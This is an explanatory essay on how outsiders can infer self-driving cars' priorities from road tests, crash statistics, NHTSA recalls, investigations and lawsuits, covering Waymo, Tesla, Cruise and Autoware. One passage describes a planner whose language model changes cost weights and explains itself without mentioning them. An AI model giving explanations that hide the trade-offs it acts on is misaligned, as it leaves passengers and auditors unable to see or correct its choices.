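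"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because a decision process could ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians. It may have the goal of protecting them and pursue it well. It may have the goal of hitting them and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. Or it may have no goal and brake by reflex. All three explanations predict the same result in every possible test, so varying the tests cannot show which is correct.

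Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the car's goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the decision process together. The reflex with no goal was among the simplest explanations. The explanation with the goal reversed was about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the goal and the way the car pursues it takes only a little extra code. The measure depends on the programming language, and the result fails in some contrived languages. They concluded that an observer has to add assumptions that observation cannot supply.

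Their argument concerns people, and an auditor of driving software has better grounds for such assumptions. Engineers design a planner to find low-cost paths, so the auditor can rule out that the car is trying to hit people and repeatedly failing. It is harder to rule out less extreme errors, such as planning only a few seconds ahead or never considering a path that the auditor thinks the car rejected.

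Suppose a car squeezes past a cyclist when the oncoming lane is empty. An analyst who assumes the car could have moved over will infer that its software gives little weight to clearance. That inference is wrong if a hard limit stops the planner from crossing the centre line, because the car could then only squeeze past or wait. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes ruin the inference completely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong assumptions about decision-making led to large errors that shrank as the assumptions improved.

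### Undervalued or unseen

The false belief that matters most in driving is that nobody is in the way. Under the braking formula, a car brakes when *p*, its estimated probability that someone is in its path, exceeds *F*/(*F* + *H*). In the car's objective, hitting that person is as bad as *H*/*F* needless stops.

Suppose two cars approach a person in dark clothing at night, and neither brakes. Car A estimates *p* at 0.01 and has an *H*/*F* of 50, so its threshold is about 2%. Car B estimates *p* at 0.0005 and has an *H*/*F* of 1,000, so its threshold is about 0.1%. Car A's estimate is 20 times higher, but it doesn't brake because its software gives the person's safety a low weight. Car B's software gives safety a much higher weight but barely detected this person. Engineers would have to change the weight to repair car A and improve the sensors or training to repair car B.

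When the probability *p* is small, the decision depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *H*/*F*. This product is 0.5 for both cars, which means each car counts the risk of driving on as half as bad as a needless stop. Many obvious follow-up tests therefore fail to distinguish them.

| Test | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Night, dummy in the lane | Estimate 1%, drives on | Estimate 0.05%, drives on |
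| Same, with a reflective vest that triples both estimates | Estimate 3%, brakes | Estimate 0.15%, brakes |
| Same as the first test, but needless braking costs a third as much | Threshold falls to 0.7%, brakes | Threshold falls to 0.03%, brakes |
| Daylight, dummy in the lane | Estimate 99%, brakes | Estimate 99%, brakes |
| Daylight, dummy at the kerb with a 0.5% chance of stepping out | Drives on | Brakes |

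The vest makes both cars brake, but this does not show that both had only a recognition problem. Both also pass the daylight test with the dummy in the lane, which resembles an ordinary safety-rating test.

The last test works because both cars can detect the dummy clearly and the remaining risk is small. A 0.5% chance is below Car A's 2% threshold but above Car B's 0.1% threshold, so only Car B brakes. A tester could repeat the comparison with the dummy at different distances from the kerb and with different vehicles following.

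However, this test assumes that both cars predict the same chance that the pedestrian will step out. A car that puts a high value on people's safety would also drive on if it were sure the pedestrian would wait. The tester could film real pedestrians standing in the same way and count how many step out, but that count is a good substitute for the car's estimate only if the car predicts accurately. If the car logged its estimate, the tester would not have to infer it.

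In the Tempe crash, Uber's software mislabelled Herzberg and failed to predict her path. An analyst who assumed the software had recognised her correctly, and fitted a cost function to the car's path, would have wrongly inferred a very low penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

### What road tests revealed about cruise control

Outsiders have worked out how a simpler system, adaptive cruise control, behaves, even though carmakers do not publish its code. The system keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove planned speed patterns while the test car followed it under cruise control, and GPS receivers tracked both cars.

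The researchers assumed that each system behaved approximately like this equation:

acceleration = *k*₁(gap − *η* − *t*ₕ × own speed) + *k*₂(lead car's speed − own speed)

The car aims for a gap equal to *η*, the distance it would leave when stopped, plus the distance it travels in *t*ₕ seconds. *k*₁ sets how strongly it corrects an error in the gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it corrects a difference between its speed and the lead car's. The fifth number, *τ*, is the delay in the car's information about the gap and the lead car's speed. For each car and setting, a computer searched for the five numbers that best reproduced the recorded speeds.

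For one full-size sedan at its closest setting, the equation predicts that the car will brake at only 0.26 m/s² if the gap is 5 metres too short, but at 0.68 m/s² if the lead car is 2 m/s slower. This system therefore reacts mainly to differences in speed and takes quite a while to correct a gap that is too short.

Gunter and colleagues fitted the numbers to a short stretch in which the lead car alternated between 49 and 55 mph, then tested them on the remaining data. The average errors were 0.1 to 0.8 m/s in speed and 1.1 to 9.5 metres in the gap. The largest gap error came from a test where the lead car briefly slowed and sped up again. The following car in that test was a hybrid that braked well but accelerated slowly, and the equation treats braking and accelerating alike.

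All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following-distance settings. In a line of such cars, each car slows more than the one in front, which can create a traffic jam with no obvious cause. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) had found the same for an electric luxury sedan.

The researchers then tested their prediction with eight real cars, a leader followed by seven identical sedans. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the last car slowed by 25 mph. This took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The fitted equation had correctly predicted that the slowdown would grow, but not that it would grow enough to switch the system off.

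Wang and Delle Monache (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, examined four common equations for how one car follows another. In theory, observing only the gap between the cars is enough to determine each equation's parameters in almost all conditions. But for two of the equations, including a close relative of the one Gunter and colleagues used, they found test drives that could not distinguish between different sets of parameters.

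When both cars travel at the same constant speed, the equation reduces to gap = *η* + *t*ₕ × speed. A 30-metre gap at 25 m/s could then mean a stopping gap of 5 metres plus 1 second of travel, or 10 metres plus 0.8 seconds. Measuring the gap at a sufficiently different speed would distinguish them.

The two speeds used for the fit, 49 and 55 mph, may have been too close together. For one large SUV that could follow traffic to a complete stop, the fitted equation predicts a stopped gap of 14.5 metres at the closest setting and only 5.1 metres at the longest. These numbers are more likely an artefact of the fit than the car's real behaviour. Across the fitted speed range, adding 9.3 metres to *η* and taking 0.4 seconds off *t*ₕ changes the steady gap by only about half a metre. In stop-and-go traffic at 5 m/s, the same change alters the gap by more than 7 metres. The fitted equation could therefore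 predict motorway driving well and still be badly wrong in a queue.

The method worked as well as it did because the task was narrow. The test car stayed in one lane behind one clearly visible vehicle, and the researchers controlled that vehicle's speed. The results describe how the systems respond but don't explain why. Engineers might have chosen weak corrections for comfort or fuel economy, or because the sensors were noisy. Even in this simple task, the method doesn't fully separate perception from control, because the fitted delay includes the time the sensors take to filter noisy measurements.

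Nobody appears to have published a comparable fit of how Waymo's or Tesla's cars trade people's safety against progress and comfort. A Tesla owner could attempt one on a track. An outsider studying Waymo's cars would have to rely on video of ordinary traffic, and may not know the car's planned route.

### What fleet crash rates show

Waymo's crash record is much larger than any track test could produce. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive.

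| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

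An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general finding. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not disclose their mileage.

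Critics question the comparison with human drivers more than the crash count. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes cause fewer injuries. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, but nobody can tell whether darkness made its cars more likely to crash without knowing how much each group drove at night.

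Deaths are still too rare to compare. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles to compare them, and that most of its driving has been in places with relatively good conditions. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that the question remains open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in danger roughly 80% to 90% less often on many measures. The evidence on injuries favours that reply, but Koopman is right about deaths.

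The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* examines a report in which New York transit advocates found that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion. With only three crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be from 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles, a range that includes the New York rate of about 0.009. The New York rate is less than one-twentieth of the human benchmark Waymo uses, so the two probably count serious injuries differently. For all injury crashes, which are much more numerous, Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles and the New York fleet's was 2.15.

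These figures are good evidence about outcomes, but we cannot infer from them the objective that produced those outcomes. Two fleets could each injure ten pedestrians in a million encounters for different reasons. If one fleet detected none of the ten, it has a perception problem. If the other detected them all but judged them too unlikely to step out to justify braking, it may be putting too little value on people. A company can also lower its crash rate by choosing slower streets, without changing the driving software. Waymo's total also covers several years of software releases, so it does not describe the trade-offs of any one release.

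The types of crash narrow the possibilities a little. If Waymo's cars avoided pedestrians by constantly braking for nothing, other drivers would probably run into them more often. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS study, found that other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This makes it less likely that Waymo's cars combine poor perception with a very low threshold for braking. The penalty for hitting a person could still have many different values, because a car that detects people early can usually avoid them by braking gently, whatever the penalty.

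Crash rates also don't reveal priorities that seldom lead to a collision. When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the distance still counts as crash-free driving.

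## What recalls, investigations and lawsuits have revealed

Most of the school buses that Waymo's cars drove past are missing from its crash statistics but appear in federal records. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, which the company may already have sent to the cars. In the report, the company describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, and sometimes mentions a rule, threshold or internal score that it has not described elsewhere.

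The company writes the recall report itself, in a few cautiously worded pages. The description of the remedy is often the most informative part, because describing what the new software will stop doing also reveals what the old software did. The box for the cause of the defect is often empty or contains only "NR", for "not reported".

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a driving rule unusually clearly. From October 2020, cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions held. The driver's profile settings had to allow it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every driver has to stop, at less than that speed. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, near the junction. Visibility had to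 be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

The filing is direct evidence of a specified objective. Tesla's engineers decided that the car could break a traffic law when the software classified the junction as clear. The filing doesn't include their reason, which might have been to save time, make the ride smoother or match what human drivers do.

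Two of the conditions depend on what the software detected, so the car could still roll through if the cameras missed a cyclist. Tesla also didn't define "relevant", "near" or "sufficient visibility", so an outsider who knows all seven conditions can't work out how close a pedestrian had to be for the car to stop.

The feature was in use for 15 months. Tesla met with NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it in the 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

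Tesla could list the conditions because engineers had written them down. A network that learned rolling stops by imitating human drivers would have no such list. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, from 2023, is much vaguer. It describes manoeuvres that could infringe "local traffic laws or customs", such as continuing straight from a turn-only lane, and lists the cause as "NR".

### Waymo's damage score for a utility pole

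On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The pole was in the car's intended path. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided. The perception system had given the pole "a low damage score".

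Waymo did not define the score. It is probably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which a car needs to drive over a paper bag without braking hard. If so, the score combines classification with priority. In the braking formula, a low score would mean a low *H*, which represents how bad the collision would be. If the software treats hitting an object as one-fiftieth as bad as a needless stop, the braking threshold rises to about 98%. The software could calculate a 97% chance that something was in the car's way and still not brake. Waymo's software may not use the score this way, but the example shows how a car can hit an object that it has detected.

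The condition about neighbouring objects shows how testers could be misled. A car that steered round a pole with a rubbish bin beside it might have been avoiding the bin, but a tester who filmed a hundred such passes would have concluded that the car avoided poles.

Waymo changed the software and added hard edges near poles to its map. It did not disclose the score's scale, the threshold for a "low" score or which other objects had received low scores. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before a car hit a pole.

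### Why Waymo's cars moved off from school buses

In the school-bus recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, Waymo described how its software could put keeping out of other vehicles' way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again too soon. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

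The remedy shows that this was a matter of priority, because the updated software would no longer "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for a bus with its signals on.

The rule about obstruction was not new, however. Waymo traced the behaviour to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do and caused it to wrongly judge that the car was obstructing a bus. Before that release, a tester could have staged hundreds of school-bus stops without seeing the car move off, because the two goals did not conflict in those situations. The update to path prediction exposed a ranking that was already in the software. A change to any part of the system, including parts that have no settings for priorities, can therefore make old test results unreliable.

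Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. The company noticed in October that these events were becoming more frequent, and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall, but the filing doesn't include that rate or Waymo's own.

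The counts in the public record differ. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The Straits Times reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. A violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and some of the violations may have had causes other than the one in the recall. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

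The incident that prompted NHTSA's first inquiry may be an example. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The letter says the car failed to "stop and remain stopped", which could mean that it stopped briefly or not at all. If it never yielded, the explanation in the recall doesn't obviously apply.

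### What happened after the repair

A district official told School Transportation News that Austin had provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). A short test with cooperative drivers could easily miss a fault that depends on particular traffic conditions.

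The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, has also published preliminary findings on a later case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended.

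The question is rare public evidence of how the software classified an object. It had evidently detected a possible school bus with its signals on, but without enough confidence to proceed without a person's answer. This case looks quite different from the one in the recall, where the software yielded to a bus and then treated it as an obstruction. Here a person gave the wrong answer, and the system acted on it even though the stop arms were in plain view. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The agent may have had a poor picture, too little time or unclear instructions, and each problem would need a different fix.

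The design also determines how much evidence from its own sensors the car will disregard when a person contradicts it, a priority that the November repair did not necessarily change. NHTSA had asked about this less than six weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December requesting the criteria that Waymo's software or remote staff used to decide whether a car could proceed despite a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about the industry's use of remote staff.

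Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still. The NTSB is also examining incidents on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents.

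That finding shows that the problem continued after the repair, but the repair may still have reduced it. Waymo had installed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, only about two months before it completed the repair, but almost a year passed between the repair and the query. For example, suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the repair and three a month in the following year. The monthly rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 36 of the 56 incidents, or 64%, would have come after the repair.

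To calculate the real rate, an outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars met. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each vehicle had met. The public notice of the query doesn't include the number of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post by someone who read the notice, reports that NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

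Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is relevant, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation.

### Construction zones and floods

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that the software had not recognised and into motorway construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the problem to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise that it had reached a construction zone, or both.

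The filing uses the same "and/or" description for all seven Waymo cars, so an outsider cannot tell which problem each one had. A car that recognised the closed lane and entered it to avoid something else had its priorities wrong, while a car that mistook the lane for an open one had a recognition problem. Waymo's engineers have the logs and may well know which explanation fits each car.

The remedy doesn't show whether the old software failed to recognise construction zones or gave them too little weight, because the new software recognises them better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows down when the car may be in a construction zone, which is sensible because it helps even when the software isn't sure what it has detected. Waymo did not identify the "other hazards". Entering a closed lane might have been the safer choice if they were vehicles about to hit the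 car, but not if they were misread shadows or debris.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, is more specific. It states that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The fault therefore lay in how the software responded to the flood, since it had detected it. The software may have weighed the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, or "potentially" may reflect a low estimate of the water's depth. To tell which, an engineer would need the estimate the software made at the time.

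### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner.

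The published findings include no timeline like the one from Tempe. They do not include when the software detected her, how it labeled her or how much the car slowed before impact. The collision is therefore not yet evidence that the software undervalued children. A child who runs out from between two tall vehicles may be invisible until it is too late to stop, whatever the planner's priorities.

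NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution in the seconds before the child appeared, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby. The impact was about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. A record of its speed along the street would show whether it had sped up as soon as the limit allowed or stayed slower because of the queue.

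The official descriptions differ slightly, in a way that affects what a careful driver would have expected. NHTSA first reported that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described a queue of cars at a stop sign, with a child getting out of one of them. Car doors opening in a queue outside a school strongly suggest that children may cross, and software that treated the queue as ordinary waiting traffic would have missed that sign.

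### How Cruise's car misjudged a collision

The fullest public account of a robotaxi's decisions since Tempe concerns Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving company. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

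Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 published the firm's report along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misjudged the woman's location at the moment of impact and so had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after more serious ones. Because of the misclassification, the car began to pull out of traffic instead of staying put. A side camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not correctly classify or track them.

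The car stopped dragging her because it detected that one of its wheels was turning abnormally and treated this as a mechanical fault. It did not stop because it had recognised a person, though a witness might reasonably have thought so.

The case resembles the school-bus recall. In both, developers had given the car a sensible instruction to keep out of other people's way, and a mistaken judgement about the situation triggered it at the wrong moment. Both companies had let the car move off without first establishing that nobody was in danger, and someone could have questioned that choice before either incident. Neither company had decided that clearing the road mattered more than a person under the car or a child near a bus.

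Cruise's staff briefed officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, they planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Because Cruise had paid for the review, the finding on intent warrants caution.

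Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits that October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Someone outside the company who relied on the first report would have known that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped, but would have had no reason to look for the instruction that made it move again.

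### Crash reports and blacked-out answers

Cruise had to file its report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes and lets them report many less serious ones monthly. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed its formal report five days later.

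The order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. This helps explain why a crash report prompted the Santa Monica inquiry, while NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the school-bus inquiry. Without a bystander's video, the public might have learned about that behaviour much later.

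NHTSA publishes the crash data, but it has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and for the written account of what happened. An outsider needs the version to link a crash to a particular release, and any trace of the software's reasoning would appear in the written account.

Tesla used this option to have whole accounts withheld for years, while Waymo has usually let NHTSA publish its accounts with small deletions. One Waymo account, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* with only the street names missing, describes a car that pulled to the right and stopped for a passing school bus, which then turned and scraped the car's rear. The account describes where the vehicles went but not what the software predicted, so a reader can't tell whether the software had predicted that the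 bus would turn.

NHTSA's own investigators asked for much more in the school-bus inquiry. They requested video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for others. They also wanted a brief explanation of each decision, with extra views of the software's perception and planning where the video did not make the reason clear, and information on how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses. With honest answers, anyone could distinguish a recognition error from a wrong priority in most of the cases above.

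The public rarely sees companies' answers to NHTSA's questions. A company that claims confidentiality must submit a complete version for NHTSA and a redacted one for publication. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to the Santa Monica inquiry, many pages have NHTSA's questions with no answers under them, including one about how the cars "detect and classify children and groups of children". Waymo presumably claimed confidentiality for the missing text.

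The questions are still useful because they show which records investigators expect a company to have. NHTSA's correspondence can also show what a company had not yet settled. In an email about the 19 Austin incidents, Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times the district requested and whether it would file a recall for any fix. Under NHTSA's procedure, the letters in which companies argue for confidentiality are not confidential, so outsiders can request and read them.

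### Trade secrets in court

In January 2022 Waymo sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's application for a driverless permit. An unidentified person had requested the application under the state's public records law. The disputed passages included Waymo's answers about how its cars handle certain driving conditions, when they need human help and how the company analyses collisions. The DMV did not defend disclosure, and in February a Sacramento judge issued an injunction keeping the passages secret.

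The suit confirmed that a regulator holds written answers to these questions, but it didn't reveal their content. It also doesn't show that the answers were embarrassing, since a company with excellent answers would have the same commercial reason to hide them.

*Benavides v. Tesla* revealed more, but only after years of litigation. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance feature, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator.

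Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla maintained for years that it could not find it. An independent hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the package on its own servers. Its lawyers conceded that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything on purpose.

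In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million in damages against it, mostly punitive. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict concerns legal responsibility for a defective product and inadequate warnings, so it doesn't establish what Autopilot was optimising for. The dispute over the data showed that a company's statement that no record exists may reflect only how hard it has looked. Anyone investigating a crash should preserve the car's computer before it overwrites its memory.

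### Reasons for secrecy

Companies say disclosure would help competitors. When *The Washington Post* sued for unredacted crash reports, Tesla argued that rivals could use the version numbers to work out how well each release performed. That is true, but buyers and researchers want to make the same comparison. A version number doesn't reveal how the software works, and data about a release quickly loses commercial value once the company replaces it.

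The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed answers like those in Waymo's DMV file. A description of how a car detects a half-hidden child could save a competitor years of work. But companies could publish a priority without revealing the method behind it. Waymo could state whether a car may pass a stopped school bus based on what a remote agent tells it, without explaining how its cameras recognise the bus. Tesla's list of conditions for rolling stops did this and revealed very little about the engineering.

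Waymo also argued in the DMV case that companies would tell regulators less if they expected their answers to become public. This is a serious objection, because regulators depend on details that companies volunteer. Cruise's conduct doesn't support it, though, since its staff left out the most important fact even when they briefed officials in private.

Privacy is a good reason to delete names, faces and addresses from an account, but not to withhold all of it, as Waymo's lightly edited crash reports show.

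| Channel | What it revealed | What it left hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling-stop recall | Seven conditions for breaking a traffic law | The reason for the feature, and the meaning of "relevant" and "near" |
| Waymo's utility-pole recall | A damage score that affects what the car avoids | The scale, the threshold and which other objects scored low |
| Waymo's school-bus recall | Avoiding obstruction outranked staying stopped, and a prediction update exposed it | How often it happened per bus encountered |
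| Waymo's construction-zone recall | Wrong priorities, poor recognition or both | Which explanation applied to which car |
| NHTSA's inquiries | The records investigators consider necessary, and that most school-bus incidents followed the repair | Most of Waymo's answers and the total number of incidents |
| NTSB's preliminary findings | The car's question about the Austin bus, and the agent's wrong answer | Why the agent was wrong, and when the Santa Monica car detected the child |
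| Cruise's outside review | A misclassified impact that triggered a pull-over | The software and data behind the error |
| Crash reports to NHTSA | The time, the type of crash and sometimes a written account | Often the software version, and almost always the predictions and labels |
| Waymo's suit against the DMV | That written answers about difficult situations exist | The answers |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Crash data that Tesla had said it could not find | The trade-offs in Autopilot's design |

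## What an audit with inside access could examine

In its school-bus inquiry, NHTSA asked Waymo for video, planned paths and the software's predictions about other vehicles. An auditor with full access could also ask for the class list, the cost function and the training rewards, and could rerun the software on recorded data. No company appears to have let an outsider publish such an audit. Anyone can practise the early steps, though, on three open-source projects: openpilot, driver-assistance software that the American company comma.ai makes for ordinary cars; Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; and Autoware, which a non-profit foundation maintains.

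### Fixing the version

The auditor first has to make sure that every later result concerns the same software. To do this, the auditor copies the program code, network weights, settings files and map, then calculates the copy's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters any part of the copy. The auditor can then pick cars at random from the fleet and check that their software gives the same hash. The copy should include the map because Waymo fixed its utility-pole fault partly by editing the map. It should also include the instructions to remote staff, since a remote agent's answer sent a Waymo car past the school bus in Austin.

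The trade-offs may change even in a frozen copy of the software. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model can reset the weights, using whole numbers from 0 to 10, to suit the situation or a passenger's request. The model is instructed to explain each change in simple terms without mentioning weights, parameters or costs. An auditor would therefore need a log of the weights in force at every moment, because the explanations leave them out.

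### The class list and the thresholds

An auditor could use the class list to see which kinds of people the software can tell apart, and the settings attached to each class, such as the goals in Uber's software, to see how the car responds to each kind.

Autoware Foundation's *Road User Stop* documents a module that stops the car for people in its way, and a few such settings determine which road users it responds to. By default, it responds to pedestrians and bicycles but not to motorcycles or unknown objects. If the software labelled someone "unknown", as Uber's did with Herzberg for part of her crossing, this module would ignore them.

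Autoware can stop for objects it can't identify. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* describes another module that stops for static obstacles near the car's path and has a separate sideways margin for unknown ones. An auditor has to trace an object through every module that could react to it before concluding that the car would hit it.

*Road User Stop* also has a setting that lets the car give up stopping when it cannot stop within its braking limit before running over the obstacle. The setting is off by default, whereas Uber in effect made the opposite choice when it ruled out hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

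Changing one setting can alter how the car behaves around pedestrians. Autoware's tutorial *planning tuning* adapts the software to a university campus with many pedestrians. It stops the car from steering around them by changing a setting from "true" to "false", and it also cuts a sideways safety margin from 1 metre to 0.5 so that the car's path fits in the lane. The first change affects only steering around pedestrians, but without the tutorial's explanation, a reader might mistake it for a decision to ignore them.

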